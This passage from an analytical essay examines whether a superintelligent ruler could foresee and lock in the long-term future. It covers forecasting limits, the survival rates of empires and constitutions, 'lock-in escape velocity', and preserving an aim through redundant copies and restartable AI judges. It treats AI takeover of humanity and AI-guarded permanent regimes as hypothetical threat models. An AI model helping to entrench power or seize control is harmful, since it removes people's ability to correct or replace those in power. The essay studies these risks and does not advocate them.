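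If there is such a point, a large source of surprise disappears once it is reached, but that doesn't help an agent that has to plan before then. The period before maturity would contain more new technology than all of previous history, so the agent would face Popper's problem at its worst. Some of its decisions in that period might be irreversible.

It would also be hard to know that maturity had arrived. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that physicists had probably firmly established most of the underlying principles of physics. Within seven years others had discovered X-rays, radioactivity, the electron and the first signs of quantum theory. A superintelligence would have better grounds for such a judgment than Michelson, but it could not rule out an invention it had failed to imagine.

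New religions and political ideas also change history. They have overturned governments without any new machine, and even a complete list of possible technologies would not include every argument that could persuade someone. A ruler would face this kind of surprise for as long as its subjects, or its own AI systems, could still change their minds.

### Predicting another predictor

Other agents are hard to predict because they may be trying to predict the predictor. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on such mutual prediction that holds however much computing power the agents have.

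Wolpert defines a device broadly, as something that has settings, which fix the question it is answering, and gives a yes-or-no conclusion. A computer running a simulation, a scientist with a telescope and a person remembering yesterday all count. A device can infer something if, for every yes-or-no question about that thing, it has a setting that guarantees a correct answer. Two devices are distinguishable if any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. The theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions.

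To prove this, suppose that the two devices, A and B, can each infer the other. Then A can be set to answer the question "Will B's answer be yes?", and its answer will always match B's. B can be set to answer the question "Will A's answer be no?", and its answer will always be the opposite of A's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both settings can occur at once. The two answers would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible, so at least one of the devices can't infer the other.

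Two superintelligent rivals could therefore never both be perfect predictors of each other. A device can't fully predict itself either, because it can't correctly answer whether its next answer will be no. But the theorem doesn't rule out one device that can predict all the others. It also doesn't apply to devices that are not fully independent, where the settings of one partly determine the settings of the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper by Wolpert, considers a stronger relation, in which one device can force another into any setting and correctly infer the answer it then gives. No two devices can do this to each other, so at most one device could do it to all the others.

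An agent among several equals therefore can't count on predicting them, but prediction is much easier for an agent that controls what the others see and do. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of correct answers to every question, so two rivals could still predict each other correctly 99% of the time.

In practice a rival can do more damage by acting at random. Suppose a smuggler rolls a die each night to choose one of six ports. A superintelligence that can guard only one port will catch the smuggler one night in six on average, no more often than a guard who picks a port without thinking. The superintelligence could do better by guarding more ports or taking away the die, but both would rely on power rather than foresight.

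### How well people predict society

One of the best tests of how predictable people are in practice is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child and collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave these data to 160 teams and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams could use any method, and many used machine learning.

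The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four inputs chosen by experts. Either people's lives depend heavily on chance, or the important facts were missing from the data. The challenge's results don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a superintelligence could collect far more data than any survey but could not remove real chance.

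It can be possible to predict a society without being able to predict the individuals in it. If each of a million people has an independent 1% chance of dying this year, nobody can say who will die, but the total will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. Life insurers rely on this. The calculation fails when one cause affects everyone at once, as in a pandemic, and the events that change a civilisation's course are often like that.

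In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts of such events by 284 experts. He found that the experts generally failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that the present trend would continue. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues assessed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing aspects of politics over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat educated generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage at predicting changes to national borders. So experts can foresee some political changes decades ahead, at least when those changes require years of visible preparation. Borders depend more on sudden events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

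Skill can also lengthen the horizon considerably. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters. Superforecasters were as good at separating events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. These two figures can't show whether greater skill multiplies the horizon or adds to it. Another equal gain in skill would extend 300 days to 1,500 if it multiplies the horizon by five, but only to 540 if it adds 240 days.

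### AI forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought such events involve a lot of unavoidable chance and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. If so, a superintelligence could forecast politics only about as far ahead as a skilled team can now.

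Professional forecasters and the best AI systems were nearly tied in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. As a team, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than nine times in ten. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

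AI has done better in other contests. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in September, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test, though the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

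Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. It adds that an earlier AI model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may mostly be repeating what human traders think. The company has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. They apply less to Wilson's comparison, in which the human forecasts were new.

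Narayanan and Kapoor's claim predicts a tie, but we would also see one if AI were in the middle of overtaking people, and AI has closed a 20-point gap in about a year. If the scores stay level while AI continues to improve at other things, that will be good evidence of a ceiling. The contests may make the ceiling look lower than it is, because organisers choose questions whose answers are in doubt and leave out easy ones, such as whether France will still exist next month.

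All these contests cover short periods. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring round, about events due to be settled between January and May, and the Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, though Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. A forecast for the year 2500 is even further from anything anyone has scored, and no test can settle the question soon.

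The questions in the contests are also mostly about what will happen, whereas a ruler needs to know what would happen if it acted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "If X happens, how likely is Y?" Experts think it has improved but still trails top superforecasters. Even a correct answer might not tell a ruler what its actions would cause. If umbrella sales rise tomorrow, rain is more likely, but buying umbrellas won't make it rain. To steer by forecasts, a ruler has to separate causes from signs, and it usually can't run the experiment that would do this for large political changes.

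### Predictable outcomes and unpredictable paths

An agent might foresee the result of a process without foreseeing the steps. A modern chess program, for example, will almost certainly beat any human player. On the standard rating formula, a player with an 800-point advantage should score about 99% over many games. A spectator can be confident that the program will win without predicting a single move, and a spectator who could predict every move could play as well as the program. Yudkowsky has used chess to argue that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would beat them.

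This is a good reply to anyone who thinks foresight must be detailed. Similarly, Kyrou and colleagues correctly expected the caged mosquito populations to collapse without knowing which cage would collapse first. But the reply works best when the sides are unequal. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, which makes results hard to predict. A match between two equally good chess programs is also hard to predict. A superintelligence could expect to win a struggle with people, but it couldn't be as confident about a struggle with its equal.

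Chess also has features that history lacks. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The program looks ahead only part of the way to the end of the game, then judges whether the positions it could reach are promising, for example whether its king is safe. It can do so because its developers or its training drew on millions of finished games. Nobody has a record of even one finished civilisation, so nobody knows which features of a society in the year 3000 would be promising signs for the year 1,000,000. An agent could practise on simulated histories, but its judgments would be only as good as the simulations.

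An agent might partly fill this gap by gathering generally useful resources before it knew what it would need them for. That is a sound strategy for staying powerful, but the agent would still have to learn how to use those resources to create the society or biosphere it wanted.

Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot, and to a ball that rolls over hills before it comes to rest in a valley. The comparisons explain how a turbulent past could lead to a settled future. They don't show that anyone could choose that future, since a gambler who knows that the ball will stop still doesn't know where.

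Suppose the landscape has several valleys and an agent can push the ball into one or another. On a slope, the agent needs little foresight, because a slightly misjudged push doesn't change which valley the ball reaches. Near a ridge, a tiny error can send the ball down the wrong side, and the agent has to know both that the ball is near a ridge and what lies in each valley. The outcome of a trajectory is therefore hardest to foresee when the trajectory is easiest to change.

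### How much foresight is enough

An agent that keeps correcting its course needs to see only as far ahead as its corrections take to work. A driver on a dark road needs headlights that reach beyond the car's stopping distance, however long the journey is.

The formula for chaos gives a rough estimate of the time available. Suppose a harmful trend in a society doubles every ten years, the ruler first notices it when it affects 1% of the population, and it becomes disastrous at 16%. That leaves four doublings, or 40 years. A remedy that takes 20 years to work would be in time, but one that takes 50 would have to start before the trend could be measured, so the ruler would have to predict it. Sensors ten times as sensitive would add about 33 years. Better monitoring can therefore replace much of the need for foresight, provided that the trend grows gradually and leaves signs.

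The ozone layer shows both the strength and the limits of correction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They expected a gradual loss and did not foresee the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases. The gases last for decades, so scientists do not expect Antarctic ozone to recover until around 2066. Governments did not need an accurate forecast of the damage to act, but it helped greatly that chemists already understood the cause and that ozone forms again once the gases are gone.

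Distance can make the delay much longer. Forethought imagines small, fast spacecraft that carry an AGI to other stars, build an industrial base there and put up radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If a settlement 1,000 light years away went wrong, the news would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, and a reply would take another 1,000. The sender would have to foresee 2,000 years of the settlement's history, or trust the AGI there to notice and correct its own mistakes.

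Irreversible choices need the most foresight, because errors can't be corrected later. Suppose an agent is considering a permanent change to the biosphere that would gain 100 if it turned out well and lose 1,000 if it turned out badly. If the agent must decide now or never, it should go ahead when it is at least 91% sure of a good result. If it could instead wait a century, lose 5 from the delay, and learn for certain which result to expect, it should go ahead at once only if it is more than 99.5% sure. The option of waiting raises the standard of foresight most when the possible loss is large and the loss from delay is small.

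A long-lived agent would face many such choices. If it made 100 of them, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 61%. It could improve its odds by making fewer irreversible choices, trying changes on a small scale first, or keeping what it needed to reverse them, such as seeds and frozen embryos of the species it was about to remove.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A species in decline may go extinct before the agent has finished studying it, and a rival may use the delay to do something permanent. An agent without rivals would have fewer reasons to hurry, so it could manage with less foresight than one in a race. But it would have to resist making its early decisions permanent, because that is when it would know least about their consequences.

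## What lock-in means and how long it could last

An early decision shapes the distant future only if its effects last. Writers on the subject call an event with such lasting effects a lock-in, but some important cases count as lock-ins under only some of their definitions.

### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used "lock-in" for a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* objects that whether something is almost impossible to change depends on whose abilities count. Suppose a ruler builds AI guards that could repeal the laws they enforce but never want to. The guards could easily change the laws, even though the people living under them would find it almost impossible.

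Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at some date if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Their imagined observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. They admit that this definition treats a ruler who rashly made a first guess permanent the same as a thoughtful society that is still open to new arguments but unlikely to meet one that changes its mind.

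The philosopher William MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if history could easily have gone another way, if its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if they predictably make the future better or worse. The last condition makes this the narrowest of the definitions. If a world government chose one of two equally good calendars and kept it for ever, the choice would not qualify, because it would settle a lasting feature of civilisation without making the future better or worse.

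The table applies the definitions to some difficult cases.

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Far fewer likely outcomes | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an equally good civilisation replaces ours |
| A dictator could relent but never does | Not if the dictator's own options count | Yes, if an informed observer could have predicted it | Yes, if the future would otherwise have been better or worse |
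| Society repeats a cycle of boom and collapse | Yes, if nobody can break the cycle | Yes for the cycle, but not for which phase a distant year falls in | Yes, if society could have avoided the cycle and been better or worse off |

Human extinction would be permanent, but civilisation might later return, so a claim about lock-in has to name the feature that is locked in. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation while Earth remained habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances are taken as 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region would stay without a civilisation. These figures are guesses, since humans are the only species known to have built a civilisation.

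MacAskill considers the dictator a central example of what people worry about, and a definition that left it out would be a poor guide to the future. The dictator's subjects, and the animals and forests under the regime, would fare the same whether the ruler couldn't relent or simply never did. Ord's definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to try persuasion, because it distinguishes a situation nobody can change from one that somebody refuses to change.

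If lock-in means that society stays in one state, then a society that repeatedly cycles between boom and collapse is not locked in. This is a problem for the definition, because that society's long-run course could still be highly predictable, with only the timing in doubt.

### Survival at a constant risk

How long an arrangement lasts depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that it will end, given that it has survived so far. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ht) and the expected duration is 1/h. At 1% a year, an arrangement lasts 100 years on average. About 37% of such arrangements reach their hundredth year, and about one in 22,000 reaches its thousandth. At a constant rate, an arrangement that has lasted 900 years is as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

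Surviving for a very long time therefore requires a very low hazard rate. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate has to be about one in 1.4 million per year.

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a rate of this kind to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how it affects the far future. In his example, a philanthropist could spend $1 million either on public health, gaining about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the chance of human extinction in the next thousand years.

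The second option makes a difference only until something cancels its effect. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might arise that would have replaced humans if they had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

Tarsney deliberately chooses pessimistic numbers. He assumes that if everyone on Earth spent a thousand years working only on humanity's survival, they would raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million-dollar donation buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people stay on Earth and civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the donation is worth about 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year its effect lasts. To match the public health option, the effect must last about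 83 million years on average, so r must be below 0.000000012 per year.

If people instead spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Much more is at stake later, so r can be as high as 0.000135 per year, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks a rate that low is plausible but far from obvious. He thinks the first threshold, for a civilisation confined to Earth, is extremely demanding, though less pessimistic assumptions about the other numbers would relax it a great deal.

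Tarsney's model also shows that an action has a lasting effect only if the situation that would have existed without it would have lasted too. Suppose a ruler founds a world government that survives for a million years, but one just like it would have formed a century later anyway. The ruler's contribution lasts only a hundred years. An agent that wants to determine the long run therefore has to find choices where either outcome would persist. Trivial examples are easy to find, such as Tarsney's case of burying an object that doesn't corrode, which will probably still be there in a million years.

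### Whether effects wash out

Many people suspect that nothing short of extinction lasts in a way that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this view persistence scepticism. It holds that even world wars and global dictatorships eventually stop making a difference. Tarsney thinks events probably cancel the effects of reforms to institutions or values at a higher rate than they cancel the effects of extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if their ancestors failed to.

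MacAskill replies that this objection would also make an AI takeover unimportant in the long run. AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so civilisation would continue under different control. Anyone who thinks that such a takeover would matter for millions of years already accepts that something other than the end of civilisation can have lasting effects. This is a fair challenge to people who raise the objection but think a takeover would matter in the long run. It gives sceptics who doubt that a takeover would matter in the long run no reason to change their minds.

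Nobody knows a new regime's hazard rate, meaning its chance of ending in a given year, and this uncertainty raises the chance of very long survival. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1% chance of ending each year, or sturdy, with a 0.01% chance. The average of the two rates is about 0.5%, and a regime with that constant rate would have a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. But the actual chance is about 45%, because nearly all the sturdy regimes would survive. As Tarsney notes, the hazard rate an observer should expect falls over time in such cases, even though no regime is getting safer. The longer a regime has lasted, the more likely it is to have been sturdy from the start.

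So a sceptic needs to be confident that sturdy regimes are impossible or extremely rare. History offers some evidence on that.

### How long empires, states and constitutions have lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an empire's chance of ending in a given year did not depend on its age. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.45% a year.

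Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted at least 210, close to the 207 expected if an empire's risk of ending stayed constant as it aged. At that constant risk, about six of the 168 should have reached a thousand years, and at least five did. A statistical test found no significant departure from a constant risk, but this does not prove that the risk was constant.

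The reigns of individual rulers follow the same pattern. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that their reigns ended at a constant rate, half of them within 10 years. An emperor therefore had about a one in eight chance of reigning for at least 30 years, and one who had reigned for 20 was no more secure than a new one.

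Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. They used survival analysis, which compares the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had lasted until then. Their sample contained 324 premodern states, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023). A second database of 291 political units showed the same pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

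The studies may disagree partly because it is hard to say when a state ends. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database that Scheffer's team used. An "end" in that database can be a complete collapse, a change in the form of government (as when Rome went from republic to empire), or the replacement of one ruling family by another. Kemp also left out Elam and the Venetian Empire because their statehood or dates were too uncertain. Both are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data, so the evidence about very long survival depends on a few disputed cases.

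Constitutions usually don't last as long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that national constitutions written since 1789 have a life expectancy of about 19 years. If constitutions faced a constant risk of ending each year, only about one in 200 would last a century. The American one has lasted far longer, so the risk evidently varies a lot between countries. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, which suggests that an arrangement can last longer by giving up some of its original content. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, similarly observes that societies that survived crises and lasted much longer had to reinvent themselves.

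None of these studies found that states become less likely to fall as they age, as they would if governments got better at entrenching themselves over time. At the rate at which empires fell in Ciliberti's data, the chance of one lasting a million years is about one in 10¹⁴⁵⁷. For a 50% chance, the rate would have to be nearly 5,000 times lower. Anyone who expects a regime to last that long has to explain why it would differ so much from every earlier one.

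### Removing the old causes of collapse

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman try to give such an explanation. They go through the reasons past governments fell and argue that AGI could remove each of those reasons.

Outside interference is one reason regimes end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Even peaceful neighbours can undermine a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were plainly richer and happier. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it or to make its own system look worse by comparison.

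Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, because most lose power in other ways before old age kills them.

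New technology can upset a regime by helping its opponents or spreading their ideas, as the printing press helped Protestantism. This cause would disappear at technological maturity, once there was nothing major left to invent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might stop mattering sooner, because a ruler with overwhelming power could survive an invention that slightly favoured its enemies. The last cause is rebellion. Loyal AI guards would not join a rebellion and would stop others from starting one.

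The argument is persuasive about each cause, and it shows that the historical rate need not apply to a regime run by AI. But when several independent causes can each end a regime, their hazard rates add up, so the causes that remain limit how long it can last. If a regime removed 99% of the risk that empires faced, its expected duration would rise from 298 years to 29,800. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to remove about 99.98%.

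To last, a regime would also have to avoid adding new risks. Tarsney points out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of today's worst threats, so a decline in familiar dangers is weak evidence that total risk is declining. A regime run entirely by AI, for example, would be exposed to faults in its AI, a risk no past empire faced.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also note that if AI speeds up thinking, negotiation and invention, wars and shifts of power could become proportionally more frequent. If history ran ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the average empire would last 30 years. They think this would give leaders a strong reason to invest in stability early, if only to stay alive and in power for the rest of their natural lives. They seem right about the motive, but the faster pace also means that the regime would start out with a higher chance of collapsing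 in any given year than past empires had.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also give a reason to expect lock-in eventually, even if it is unlikely in any one year. If the world has a fixed 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent arrangement, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and is almost certain to do so within ten thousand. This is the earlier survival formula, applied to how long today's changeable world lasts. The conclusion depends on the arrangement being permanent. If such arrangements lasted only a thousand years on average, the world would repeatedly enter and leave them, and would spend about half its time in them over the long run.

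### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could last indefinitely even if its leaders could at first secure power for only a limited time. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to find a way of staying in power for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after a similar idea about ageing in which medicine extends people's lives faster than time passes.

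This makes lock-in much easier to start. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain, a regime could spread the cost over centuries, use technology that did not exist when it began, and decide later exactly what to make permanent. Lock-in might happen without anybody choosing it at a single moment.

Whether the process makes a regime permanent depends on how fast the risk of collapse falls. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each. Seventeen periods add up to more than a million years, and the regime's chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, which is far better than any empire's. But each further period cuts that chance by a tenth, so it keeps falling towards zero.

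In this case the regime really does become safer each year, because the same 10% risk is spread over ever longer periods. The chance of surviving to a distant time t is roughly proportional to t^(−0.15). *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes this pattern, called a power law, in which the chance of surviving another year rises with age. Under a power law, the chance of surviving for ever is still zero.

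Now suppose that the chance of failure halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The regime then has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The chances of failure never add up to more than 20%, however many periods pass, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few periods. In general, a regime whose chance of failure is always below 100% can last for ever only if those chances add up to a finite total.

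In a third possibility, between these two, the chance of failure is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third, and so on, with the first period's 10% divided by the number of the period. The sum of these chances grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

| Chance of failure in successive periods | Surviving 17 periods (1.3 million years) | Surviving 26 periods (671 million years) | Surviving for ever |
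|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 70% | 67% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime like the one in the middle row is certain to fail eventually, but it would probably outlast every animal species alive today. Asking whether a lock-in would last for ever can therefore be misleading, because for most purposes one that lasts hundreds of millions of years matters as much as a permanent one.

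Halving the risk each period is hard because the periods also double in length, so the risk per year has to fall to a quarter of its previous level each time. By the seventeenth period, it would have to average about one in 430 billion per year. A regime could not check that it had reached such a rate, because even a million years without a failure would be consistent with a risk of one in a million per year. It would have to rely on theory and on tests of its parts, and it might not discover a mistake until it was being destroyed by it.

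The early periods may matter more than this arithmetic suggests. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures 10 years in power, uses them to secure 20 more, and gains AGI before the 20 are over. Such a dictator would only have to stay in power until a method of keeping it indefinitely became available, rather than keep finding new methods for a million years. If Chinese emperors are a guide, the chance of staying in power for those 30 years is about one in eight, though dictators who already had advanced AI might have a much better chance.

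MacAskill suggests that the framers of the American constitution may turn out to have achieved escape velocity. By his count, their liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States leads in developing superintelligence and uses it to enforce institutions based on those ideas, they might survive indefinitely. The framers would then have had extraordinary influence, but hardly control, since they could not have foreseen the technology on which the result depended.

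### Natural disasters and the brightening Sun

Even a regime that was secure against people would still face natural disasters. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. If the risk had been one in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in ten trillion. At one in 100,000 per year, it would have been about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower than that. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out.

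The fossil record covers much longer periods. Palaeontologists usually count five great mass extinctions in roughly the past 500 million years, or about one per 100 million years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next million years is about 1%, but the chance of 500 million years passing without one is only 0.7%. If every mass extinction ended a regime, the annual risk in the escape velocity calculation could not fall below about one in 100 million. That is more than 4,000 times the annual risk the calculation allows in the seventeenth period, so the regime would have to be able to survive almost any mass extinction.

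Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive natural disasters. They argue that these disasters threaten civilisation worldwide mainly by throwing up enough dust to block out the Sun for a few years. That would ruin farming, but machines with nuclear power would not need sunlight.

An institution that ran on buried reactors could survive a large asteroid impact with its power intact but lose much of the biosphere it had spent millions of years shaping. The asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago killed about three quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds. The institution might be able to deflect an asteroid, since NASA shifted the path of a small one in 2022, but nobody knows how to stop eruptions like those in Siberia that probably caused the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago. A regime that wanted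 to keep particular species would need stored seeds and embryos, shelters, and the patience to rebuild.

The Sun sets a more predictable limit. It grows about 1% brighter every 100 million years and will eventually make Earth too hot for complex life. Tarsney's deliberately cautious estimate is that this could happen as early as around 500 million years from now. Some microbes would survive longer, particularly deep underground. In about 5 billion years, the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and begin to swell. To have an even chance of lasting 500 million years, a regime would need an average hazard rate of about one in 720 million per year.

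A technologically advanced agent might delay the end of complex life on Earth by shading the planet, or move people and other species elsewhere. But developing the technology to do this conflicts with one of the easiest ways of staying stable, which is to give up economic growth and new technology, and with them many of the experiences that might change a society's values. Because that option is available on Earth, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years there. To outlast complex life on Earth, a society would have to keep developing technology until it could live elsewhere, and stay in control of whatever else that technology made possible.

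## Whether an aim could be kept unchanged

A regime could last for 500 million years and end up with a quite different aim from the one it started with. To bring about an outcome it chose at the start, it would have to preserve the record of its aim, keep interpreting that record the same way as circumstances changed, and stay motivated to act on it.

The record of an aim, its interpretation and the motive to follow it can each change while the others stay the same. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791. Flogging was a legal punishment then, but an American judge would strike it down today, so the interpretation has changed but the record has not. Motive can fail even when the record and its interpretation are clear, as when an official knows what the law requires and takes a bribe anyway.

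### Copying and repairing the record

Suppose an institution stores copies of its aim in three places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. At the end of each year, the institution compares the copies and rewrites them all to match the majority. The vote fails if at least two copies become corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000.

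| Copies | How often the vote fails | Chance that the record survives a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 3 times in 10,000 years | Practically zero |
| 5 | About once in 100,000 years | About 1 in 19,000 |
| 11 | About 4 times in 10 billion years | 99.96% |

Over a million years, only the set of eleven copies is safe. Each extra pair of copies makes failure about 30 times rarer, so a little more storage adds a lot of safety. But this safety depends on the yearly repair. If nobody repaired the eleven copies for a century, each would have a 37% chance of being intact, and the chance that most were intact would be only about 18%.

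Computer memory is far more reliable than this. Suppose each bit had a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A computer that compared five copies daily would have about a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte free of errors for a billion years. A petabyte is more than 600 times the size of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

These figures all assume that errors are independent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents, since a meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. They therefore propose spreading the copies around the world. But distance does not protect against a faulty software update that reaches every site, or a traitor with access to all of them. If such an event had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, five, eleven and a thousand copies would all be about equally unsafe.

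Even perfect storage doesn't guarantee a stable aim, because a computer can change an aim while working as designed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. For example, "would rather not fly" might become "refuses to fly". Error correction would then preserve the exaggeration. Keeping the original note would help, but somebody would still have to interpret it.

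### Asking the original

Written records leave a lot out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. They suggest storing an aim as a mind instead. An AI system could spend a long time discussing unusual cases with an institution's founders, and the institution could then save a copy of it. Whenever an unclear case came up, the institution would start the saved copy afresh and ask it to judge. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

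A restored judge would have had no time to drift, but it would have to learn about the case. Suppose an institution founded to protect Earth's wild species restarts its judge after 10,000 years. The judge might need to learn about engineered animals, hybrids, and wolves that have bred on another planet for 3,000 generations. Whoever briefed the judge could influence its verdict by choosing what to tell it.

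Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore restart many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all would then compare conclusions. If they disagreed, the institution would know that the verdict depended on the briefing.

Voting among judges, like voting among stored files, can't correct an error that all the copies share. If each of eleven judges had an independent 10% chance of misreading a case, the majority would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But if the judges were copied from a mind that had a 1% chance of holding a misconception about such cases, they would all inherit any such misconception, and the majority would have at least a 1% chance of being wrong. Giving the judges different briefings can reveal errors that come from a briefing, but not errors copied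 from the original mind.

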